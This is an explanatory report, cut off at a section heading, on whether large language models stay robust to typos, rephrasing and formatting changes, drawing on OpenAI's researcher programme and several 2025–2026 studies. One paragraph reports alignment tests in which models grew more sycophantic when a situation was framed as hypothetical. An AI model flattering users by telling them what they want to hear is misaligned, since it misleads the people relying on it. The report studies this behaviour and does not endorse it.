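# How robust large generative models are to rewording and typos, and whether their uneven abilities can be predicted

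## What does OpenAI's programme ask about robustness, and what does it fund?

In machine learning, a system is robust if it keeps working when its input changes in ways that should not matter. A large generative model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text, and often images, to write new text in response to a prompt. The prompt is the model's whole input, including the instructions, the question and any examples. People writing prompts misspell words, drop commas and ask the same thing in many different ways, and a robust model answers all of these versions equally well.

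OpenAI invites outsiders to study robustness through its Researcher Access Program, which gives them credits for its API, the interface through which a computer program sends prompts to a model and gets replies. OpenAI also publishes a list of questions it would like them to study. It begins the robustness entry in its *Sharing & publication policy* by remarking that generative models have "uneven capability surfaces", with surprising strengths and weaknesses. A model may solve a hard problem and then fail on one that looks easier. Researchers often call such abilities jagged. Because of both typos and unevenness, a user can't tell beforehand whether a given prompt will get a good answer.

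### The five questions

On the portal where researchers apply for credits, OpenAI lists five questions about robustness. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. How well do large generative models withstand "natural" perturbations of the prompt, such as the same idea in other words or with typos?
2. Can we predict in which domains and tasks a model is likely to be robust, and how does this relate to the training data?
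3. Are there techniques to predict and mitigate worst-case behaviour?
4. How can researchers measure robustness in few-shot learning, for example across different versions of a prompt?
5. Can developers train models to satisfy safety properties very reliably, even under adversarial inputs?

The question about adversarial inputs belongs to the study of deliberate attacks, which is a large, separate field. This report covers ordinary changes of wording and whether anyone can predict their effects.

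A small example shows what an ordinary change is.

| Version | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A train leaves at 2:40 pm and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive? | 4:05 pm |
| Rephrased | If a train sets off at 2:40 pm and needs 85 minutes for the trip, what is its arrival time? | 4:05 pm |
| With typos | A train leaves at 2:40 pm and the jouney takes 85 minutes. When does it arive? | 4:05 pm |
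| Reformatted | DEPARTURE: 2:40 pm. JOURNEY: 85 minutes. ARRIVAL: ? | 4:05 pm |
| A different task | A train leaves at 2:40 pm and the journey takes 58 minutes. When does it arrive? | 3:38 pm |

Rephrasing, misspelling and reformatting are natural perturbations, which are changes that ordinary users make without hostile intent and that keep the prompt's meaning. Swapping the digits of 85 to get 58 also looks like a slip, but it changes the problem, so a model that replies "3:38 pm" is correct. This distinction can be hard to apply. "Roughly when does it arrive?" asks for less precision than the original, and "Explain when it arrives" asks for more text. Anyone who builds a test from reworded questions has to check each one for such changes, or they will count changes of task as failures of robustness.

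An adversarial input is a prompt that someone writes on purpose to make a model fail or misbehave. In the safety document for GPT-5.2, OpenAI describes jailbreaks, the best-known kind, as prompts that "purposely try to circumvent model refusals". Intent also changes what is worth measuring, because an attacker can try a million prompts and needs only one to work. A person who misspells "journey" isn't searching for a prompt that fails, so for natural perturbations the useful measure is how often the answer gets worse across the wordings that people really use.

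The programme asks about worst cases separately because how often a model fails doesn't show whether it fails on the same items (individual test questions or problems) each time. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test under each of ten wordings, so its average is also 90%. If it fails on the same items every time, it answers 90% of the items correctly under all ten wordings. If it fails on different items each time, there may be no item that it gets right under all ten.

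Few-shot learning makes robustness harder to measure. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples before the question, such as two other train journeys with their arrival times before the journey in the table. In a statement on OpenAI's GPT-3 model, Dario Amodei, then at the company, presented this as an alternative to fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands of examples. But adding examples multiplies the ways a prompt can vary. A researcher who picks four examples from a pool of 20 and puts them in order can make 116,280 different prompts without changing the question's wording. Each prompt gives only one sample of the model's performance, so researchers have to decide how many prompts to test and whether to report the average score, the spread or the worst score.

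The question about prediction includes the hypothesis that training data explain where a model is robust. On this view, robustness depends on distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is given in use. A typo may or may not be a distribution shift. Many people on the web write "recieve", so that spelling probably appears many times in a model's training data, but very little text has every fourth letter wrong.

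### Where the questions come from

OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its API in June 2020 and soon added an academic access program. By September, the program had tens of thousands of applicants and was admitting only a very limited number, with priority for work on fairness and representation. The first results came from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

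The earliest traceable wording of the robustness entry is in an undated early version of OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy*. That version is from the GPT-3 period, when developers still needed OpenAI's approval to build a social-media application on the API. It already contains all five questions, almost word for word as in the later policy. So OpenAI wrote them about models that mainly continued text and were far weaker than those of 2026. In its 2020 post, OpenAI explained that a user could "program" the API by showing it a few examples, and that success depended on how complex the task was. This probably explains why the list includes few-shot prompts, though their inclusion seems a little dated now that most people simply ask for what they want.

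The programme's funding has changed more than its questions about robustness. In an earlier application form, the *Researcher Access Program Application*, OpenAI asked researchers what budget and timeline they expected to need. The form stated no funding limit, but OpenAI has since set one.

### The terms of the grant, and where robustness stands in 2026

OpenAI reopened applications on February 3, 2025, after revising the programme. Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, which work on any of OpenAI's publicly available models and expire after 12 months. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December. According to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the credits then take about four to six weeks to arrive, so someone who just misses a review can wait more than four months. OpenAI's flagship model can change during that wait. GPT-6 Astra was the flagship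 in September 2026 and had a successor by late November.

Applicants must currently belong to a university, a nonprofit that does research, or another research organisation, and must be in a country where OpenAI offers the API. The company says it particularly wants to support early-stage researchers and those with little money. Reviewers check that the applicant and the institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the programme's priorities. OpenAI doesn't extend or top up grants, but a researcher who uses one up can apply again and report progress. Grantees must still follow the company's usage policies, which is a bigger concern for research on attacks than for research on typos.

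It is unclear whether robustness is still one of those priorities. The entry was still on the application portal in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, a page on the company's main website, listed eight research areas in June 2026, and robustness was not among them. The closest was "Generalization and transfer learning", which covers how models generalise across domains and tasks. That overlaps with the question about prediction but hardly touches typos. Applicants can still propose work on robustness, since OpenAI calls the portal's questions illustrative and welcomes proposals on others, but they can't tell how much reviewers will care about misspelled prompts.

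In April, OpenAI (2026) also announced a Safety Fellowship for external researchers. It listed robustness as a priority area but did not specify which kind. The fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 and is a far bigger commitment than a thousand dollars of credit. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, a mentor at OpenAI and API credits, but no access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI expects them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end.

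OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* (November 2026) describes a larger scheme with a similar name but a different purpose. It offers up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT, which helps with reading and drafting but is poorly suited to sending a model thousands of slightly different prompts and recording every reply.

### What 1,000 dollars buys

A study with 500 items, ten wordings of each item and four repeats of each wording requires 500 × 10 × 4 = 20,000 calls to the model. The repeats are needed because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and without them a researcher would mistake chance variation for an effect of the wording. This variation is unavoidable with some models. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, whenever the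 model reasons before it answers.

OpenAI charges by the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as a single unit. If each call has 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the whole study uses 10 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens.

In September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, at 0.10 dollars per million input tokens and 0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the expensive GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives API prices of 8 and 40 dollars for Astra, and 2 and 10 for the mid-range GPT-6.2 Sol. At these prices, 10 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens cost 10 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.50 = 4 dollars with Luna and 10 × 8 + 6 × 40 = 320 dollars with Astra.

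| Model | Cost of the study | Studies per 1,000-dollar grant | Output tokens per call at which one study uses up the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 dollars | 250 | 99,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 80 dollars | 12 | 4,900 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 320 dollars | 3 | 1,150 |

The least certain figure in this estimate is the 300 output tokens per call. Reasoning also uses tokens, and OpenAI notes in a rate card for business customers that more reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can raise the total cost. A researcher can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 2,000 tokens per call, including reasoning, the same study would cost 1,680 dollars and the grant would not cover it. However, OpenAI halves its GPT-6 prices for batch jobs, where the researcher submits many prompts together and waits for the results,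 and robustness studies are rarely urgent.

Suppose that such a study runs each wording once, and that a set of typos changes the verdict on 50 of the 500 items, some from right to wrong and some from wrong to right. If these changes were due to chance alone, the numbers in the two directions would usually differ by no more than about 14. An accuracy drop (accuracy on the original prompts minus accuracy on the changed ones) of less than about 3 percentage points could therefore be noise. Repeating the runs lowers that threshold somewhat. Lowering it to 1 point by adding items takes nine times as many, which costs 36 dollars on Luna and 2,880 on Astra. The grant is therefore ample for precise work on a cheap model, but leaves little room for more than a coarse measurement of the strongest one.

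Credits also don't cover the slowest part of the work, which is checking whether rewordings change the meaning. Testing 500 items in ten wordings each, including the original, means checking 4,500 rewordings, or 75 hours of work at a minute each. Credits pay for running a model, so they are of limited use to someone who wants to make one more robust. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admits new users to it, so a new grantee can't train an OpenAI model on misspelled prompts and test whether it then performs better on them. That experiment needs a model whose weights the researcher can download.

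## How much do rewording and typos change what current models do?

By 2024, researchers had shown that small changes to a prompt could have large effects. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points by changing only the formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and separators. Mizrahi and colleagues found that rephrasing the instructions could change which model scored highest. Cao and colleagues had a language model paraphrase queries, and argued that a model's score under the worst wording is more informative than its average because it gives a lower bound on performance. These findings are at least two years old and may not hold for later models.

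### What typos, spaces and paraphrases cost

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested later models with many more kinds of change. They altered prompts in four ways:

- **Word-level changes:** typos, deleted small words such as "of" and "to", merged or split words, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Augmentation:** an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
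- **Paraphrasing:** a rewrite by OpenAI's GPT-4o with new words, new syntax or no set rule.

The study used six multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic). The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models from the Qwen 3 and Llama families, whose weights anyone can download.

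The team checked samples for lost information. Three experts compared originals with altered versions for the four riskiest changes: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 such pairs and found only five in which the change damaged something the answer depended on, for example by breaking up the phrase "greater than". The experts and GPT-5 agreed on 94% of the pairs that both judged. Three annotators also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

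The table shows accuracy drops in percentage points for prompts without solved examples. Each figure is for the most damaging change in its group.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
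| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Picking the worst change in each group makes the models look more fragile than they usually are. Claude Opus 4.5's 6.5-point drop comes from runs of extra spaces scattered through the text. It lost 4.3 points with typos and only 0.2 with spaces around punctuation. Its average drop over the six word-level changes is 3.2 points, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5.

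Paraphrasing lowered scores by no more than 1.2 points for seven of the eight models, and the two Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher on every paraphrased version. GPT-5's score fell further, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the choice of tests. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests, the drop ranged from 0.7 to 12.4 points. They also warn that GPT-4o may have made questions easier by standardising the language, in which case rewording by real people could lower scores more.

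The typo figures come from tests in which each word had, by default, a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people would leave in a message. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models at different typo rates. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words contained a typo, then fell steeply. Two kinds of typo lowered accuracy by 30 and 40 points on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, when applied to every word. One or two typos in a paragraph should therefore reduce accuracy little on average, at least on tasks like these.

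Adding solved examples doesn't reliably protect a model. Romanou and colleagues also gave the six open models few-shot prompts. With the examples, typos lowered Qwen 3 32B's score by 18.3 points, up from 7.5 without them, and quotation marks lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 27.3 points, up from 16.5. Typos lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score slightly less with examples than without. None of the changes swapped or reordered the examples, so these results cover only part of OpenAI's question about few-shot prompts. A fuller test would draw several sets of examples, put each set in several orders, and report the spread of scores along with the average.

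Changing the prompts also changed how the six open models ranked against each other. A single kind of change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, though many of these differences were small. Romanou and colleagues measured them with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.94. The correlation averaged 0.82 for typos, about the same as three such swaps, and 0.63 for line breaks at the ends of the prompt. With few-shot prompts, these figures rose to 0.95 and 0.74.

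The worst failures were on HumanEval, a programming test. Word-level changes cut Qwen 3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, and a variable name with a space in the middle stops a program from running. This weakness is probably rare in practice, since people tend to paste code rather than retype it.

### Separating wording from difficulty

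To find out whether models failed on the same items each time, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in correctness into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance of the success rate across items, so it is large when some items are much harder than others. V_prompt is the variance within an item when only the wording changes, averaged over all items. An item with success rate p has a within-item variance of p(1 − p).

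Suppose a model answers four items under four wordings each:

| Item | Right answers | Success rate p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5625 | 0.109 |

V_prompt is the average of the last column, 0.109. V_item is the average squared distance of the four success rates from 0.5625, which is 0.137. Their sum is 0.246. The brittleness score is the share of this sum that comes from wording, 0.109 / 0.246 = 0.44.

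In Brittlebench, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it accounted for over half of the variance across models.

These high scores are compatible with the modest drops in accuracy, particularly on a test where a model gets nearly everything right. For example, a model might always get 96 of 100 items right and get the other four right under half of the wordings. Every wording could then score exactly 98%, so that the accuracy drop is zero. Yet V_prompt would be 0.0100 out of a total of 0.0196, giving a brittleness score of 0.51. If the test were harder, so that the model always failed 46 of those 96 items, V_prompt would still be 0.0100, but the total would rise to 0.2496 and the score would fall to 0.04. The same four items are unstable in both cases, so a high brittleness score may only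 mean that little else varies.

The formula also can't separate the effect of wording from chance unless researchers run each prompt several times. If a model gets an item right half the time whatever the wording, one run under each of four wordings may well give two right answers and two wrong ones, as with item C. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat V_prompt as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Chance can have a sizeable effect even with random sampling switched off. When Hu and colleagues scored the same clean questions twice this way on five small open models, 7.5% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

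### How much of the effect comes from scoring

On the multiple-choice tests, Brittlebench's scoring program reads only the letter that a model puts inside an answer tag, so a model that writes the right answer elsewhere gets no credit. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring produces much of the sensitivity that researchers report.

Seven models each answered questions from six tests under 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in how they phrased the instructions, labelled the options and asked for the answer, but the question itself stayed the same. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

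Hua and colleagues then compared rigid scoring with scoring by a judge model. Rigid scoring either matched text against the correct answer or, for the open models on multiple-choice tests, picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reply, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

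On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point, so almost all of the apparent sensitivity had come from the rigid scoring.

Rankings also became steadier. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond correlation is still low, so the choice of template often changed the order of these models on hard science questions even with a judge. On MATH, where the rule-based scorer could recognise equivalent expressions, the correlation over all seven models was 0.96 with both methods, so the problem lies in crude rules rather than in rule-based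 scoring itself.

AI judges are also sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between verdicts when researchers reword the judging prompt. This is less of a worry for Hua and colleagues' results because they gave their judge the correct answer, found that its verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, and got nearly the same results from a second judge on ARC-Challenge.

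Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions and Romanou and colleagues reworded the question, and in both studies paraphrasing usually changed average accuracy very little. Typos and stray characters lowered accuracy more in Brittlebench, but Hua and colleagues didn't test those, so the two studies disagree less than they first appear to.

Scoring may still have inflated some of Brittlebench's drops. In a separate experiment on chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out before it answers), Romanou and colleagues left out every question for which their program couldn't extract an answer. Without chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points in that experiment under typos, deleted words and extra spaces, compared with an average of 5.1 points under the same three changes in the main results. Part of the difference could be because the experiment pooled all the questions, which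 gave larger tests more weight.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, and on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. The wording may therefore have determined whether the user got a right answer for about one question in four, although the average score barely changed.

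Some of that 27% could be due to chance. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 7.5% of answers changed between two identical runs. Even the most unstable question, one that a model gets right half the time, changes verdict in only half of all pairs of runs, so at least 15% of questions in that experiment must be unstable without any rewording. Hu and colleagues used different models and a different setup, so this is only a rough guide to how much to discount the 27%.

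Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Paraphrasing usually moved average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the majority verdict across paraphrases differed from the verdict on the original wording. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original questions and 38.4% by majority vote over all the wordings. Almost 30% of the questions received at least two different verdicts across wordings ("correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted"), but changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other.

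Average accuracy is the wrong measure for someone who needs the right answer every time, so Faghih and colleagues also count the items that a model gets right under every wording. In the four-item example, that count is one, although average accuracy is 56%. Adding wordings can only lower this count or leave it unchanged, so these worst-case scores are comparable only between models tested on the same wordings.

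### Newer models and other kinds of task

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have both had several successors, and evidence on how typos affect the newest models is limited. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 items per dataset. Recent work on rewording has mostly moved away from exam questions.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for answers of an exact length. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off. Across the 11 models in the main analysis, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 49.5% of the time, compared with 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and 24.1% of model pairs with a clear order swapped places.

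Crude scoring can't easily explain these results, because the task was to write a set number of words and a program counted them. Ambiguity can't easily explain them either, because five people all agreed that one of the negative phrasings required exactly N words, yet the models followed it 12.2 points less often than the plain instruction. Odd phrasing isn't the only cause, since in a separate comparison of nine models, moving the number to the end of an ordinary positive sentence cut compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%. When Zhan and colleagues asked for a strict data format instead of a word count, the "avoid" version did best, so there is no simple rule about which phrasing to use.

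Rewording had less effect on choices between two actions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models whether to first help a person or animal in little danger or save an object about to be damaged. They reworded 262 of these questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13, which returns a choice and no free text. None of the four showed a reliable shift. Jev's result is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion, since the estimated change in how often it chose the person or animal ranged from −22 to +10 points.

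Li and colleagues also asked each original question four times without changing the wording. At its lowest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched between the two actions on about 35% of the questions.

On creative tasks, it is harder to tell whether a reworded prompt still asks for the same thing. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how novel a model's descriptions of alien life are. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.26 on the standard prompt and between 3.80 and 6.57 on five rewordings, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 3.20 on the standard prompt and up to 5.40 on the rewordings. Both scored highest when the prompt asked for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth". This wording may call for stranger answers than "creature" does, which would make it partly a different task. Some of the variation may also be due to chance, since each wording had only ten responses.

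Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, still differ widely in how well they handle paraphrased instructions. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the latest models generally show only modest improvements.

Wording could also distort alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In a five-day project in 2026, trainees on an AI safety course tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, for dishonesty, attempts to persuade and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They made 26 variations of each prompt and ran each variation four times. They also ran each original prompt 20 times to see how much the scores changed by chance.

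The results were noisy. More capable models were not consistently steadier, and deeper changes, such as a different tone, did not consistently matter more than typos. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than chance would explain. Presenting the situation as hypothetical had the clearest effect, making models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones. However, a hypothetical question is arguably a different question. The trainees had only seven original prompts across the three tests, too few to support general conclusions. The final run cost about $80, so one of OpenAI's $1,000 grants could pay for a version with many more prompts.

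## Why does a typo or a new phrasing change the answer, and what reduces the effect?

A program called a tokenizer cuts a prompt into tokens, which the language model receives instead of individual letters. Common words usually have their own token, so a misspelling that a person barely notices can change the model's input a lot. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why typos do harm.

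### How a typo affects the answer

Their explanation has three steps:

1. The tokenizer has no token for a misspelling such as "porblem", so it splits the word into unusual pieces, perhaps "por", "ble" and "m".
2. These fragments draw attention, the calculation that sets how much information a model takes from each token. Attention weights add up to 1, so whatever the fragments gain, other tokens lose.
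3. The model then works from garbled content, with less weight on the words and numbers it needs.

In one arithmetic problem, typos raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention. Llama 3.1 8B's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number copied from the problem.

To test the explanation, Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of the words in 1,000 questions from each of four tests. Keyboard noise replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key, swaps exchanged two adjacent characters, and filler added phrases such as "um". The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test.

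| Model | Original (%) | Filler | Keyboard noise | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 84.0 | 70.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.4 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.7 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 |

Adding filler made the prompts longer but left the original words intact, and accuracy changed by less than 2 points, so the extra length can't explain the losses.

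In a second check, with less clear results, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 GSM8K problems with typos, and on the same problems padded with neutral words to the same length. Accuracy was 69.4% on the originals, 66.2% with padding and 64.2% with keyboard noise. That fits the theory, but the 2-point gap between padding and noise is only ten problems and could be chance. Swaps broke up the text as much as keyboard noise did, yet accuracy with swaps was 68.2%, higher than with padding. It is also unclear why swaps lowered this model's accuracy by about 1 point here and 28 in the main experiment, at the same rate of typos.

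Stronger evidence comes from 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean prompt correctly. When fragmentation was one standard deviation higher, the odds that typos would make the answer wrong were 1.9 times as high, or 2.8 times after adjusting for length. However, the share of words with typos varied from 5% to 30% across these prompts, so the most fragmented prompts also tended to be the most misspelled.

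Fragments don't always do harm. Zhu and colleagues imitated the errors scanning software makes when it confuses characters that look alike. Putting these errors in 20% of words produced about three times as much fragmentation as swaps in 10% of words. Yet Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 95% on 100 original GSM8K problems, scored 93% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues think that scanning errors leave pieces that appeared in the model's training data. Another possibility is that a misread digit, such as an O for a 0, is easier to recognise than a pair of swapped digits.

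To separate garbled content from misplaced attention, the team ran 100 GSM8K problems through each model with and without swaps. They then repeated the misspelled run, copying in the attention pattern, the token content or both from the clean run. Swaps had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 34 points. Restoring the content recovered 19 of those points and restoring both recovered 24, but restoring only the attention lowered accuracy by another 14. With only the attention restored, the model attends to the right place in the prompt, but the content there is still wrong.

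Restoring both recovered about half of the loss in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but gave no reliable gain in Qwen3.5-9B. Restoring the content alone helped reliably only in Llama. These gains are partly artificial, because the transplanted content includes any digits that the swaps had changed. In a separate experiment, reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy by up to 31 points, so these fragments evidently still help a model work out the intended word.

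### When a typo changes the question

Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as keeping the intended meaning, but some of the typos were in numbers. Swapping the digits of a number changes the right answer, as with the 85-minute train journey.

Among 237 GSM8K answers that were right on the clean prompt, 77% became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. After accounting for hits on numbers, neither the share of damaged tokens nor the attention they drew predicted which answers failed, though diverted attention may still describe what happens inside the model.

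Another experiment used problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swaps in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

Part of the measured loss therefore comes from lost information, not brittleness. No model can tell that 58 should have been 85 unless something else in the problem shows it. The 33% is better evidence of brittleness, though it includes some chance variation, because an answer that starts out right can only stay right or become wrong.

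Damaged numbers may also explain why accuracy fell so early. With swaps in 5% of words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 84.5% to 69.2%, whereas the accuracy of the small models that Hu and colleagues tested held steady until about 12% of words contained a typo. A fairer test would leave numbers unchanged or check each altered prompt for lost information. Romanou and colleagues did this check on a sample of their altered prompts.

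### Why a rephrasing changes the answer

A rephrasing in ordinary, correctly spelled words doesn't produce odd fragments, so it needs a different explanation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a mathematical function. At each layer, or stage of calculation, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two phrasings of a question, and let π(y | h) be the probability that the next token is y. If h₀ and h₁ are close together, then approximately

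|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the log probability changes around h₀. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. The same bound holds on a hillside, where the difference in height between two nearby points is at most the steepness times the distance. With a steepness of 0.02 and a distance of 50, the log probability changes by at most 1, so the probability changes by a factor of at most about 2.7.

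In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between phrasings grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which mostly brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together from stage to stage. They conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

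This argument has some gaps. The formula only sets an upper limit on the change, so a high limit doesn't mean the change is large. The approximation also requires the hidden states to be close, which is doubtful at a distance of 70. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too, because Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to length 1, which keeps the distance between any two at 2 or less. They can't have rescaled the language model's vectors this way, since those are 70 apart.

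They also copied the hidden state for one phrasing into the run for another, three-quarters of the way through Qwen1.5 4B. The average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 0.73, which means the probabilities went from differing roughly twelvefold to twofold. This supports the theory, although making two runs match at a late stage was always likely to bring their results closer. Copying hidden states isn't a practical way to reduce the effect.

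In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by formatting slips such as extra spaces, and then paraphrases. Reordering the instructions moved it further than small shifts in token position. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether these position shifts matter more than replacing words with synonyms. All 11 models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

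Liu and Chu looked only at the next token, which probably overstates the problem. Some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others don't, so a model that begins with "B" after one template and "The answer is B" after another would count as sensitive. Hua and colleagues found that better scoring can remove much of this kind of sensitivity without changing the model.

### Does reasoning help?

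Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps a model work out what a garbled prompt means. In the chain-of-thought experiment by Romanou and colleagues, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average accuracy drop from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or by about a seventh. The experiment covered 83,870 questions, so this small reduction is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the written reasoning 2 to 3 points lower out of 100 on altered prompts, so the changes seem to have made the reasoning slightly worse too.

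In Zhu and colleagues' tests, keyboard noise in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high and by 9.3 points with reasoning off. Without the noise, its accuracy was almost the same in both settings. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning carries early errors forward.

That conclusion is premature, because they used only 100 items per test and the results differed between tests. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a passage continues, the drop was 23 points with reasoning and 6 without. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the drop was 8 points with reasoning and 16 without. Across all 400 items, the 5.4-point difference between the two drops is close to what chance could produce.

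A setting that loses more accuracy to typos can still be the more accurate one. On GSM8K, swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2 points without chain of thought and by 20 points with it. But chain of thought had raised accuracy on the original problems from 42% to 90%, so accuracy on the misspelled ones was 70% with it and 40% without. Choosing between two settings therefore requires comparing their scores on misspelled prompts as well as their drops.

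### Correcting the prompt or combining answers

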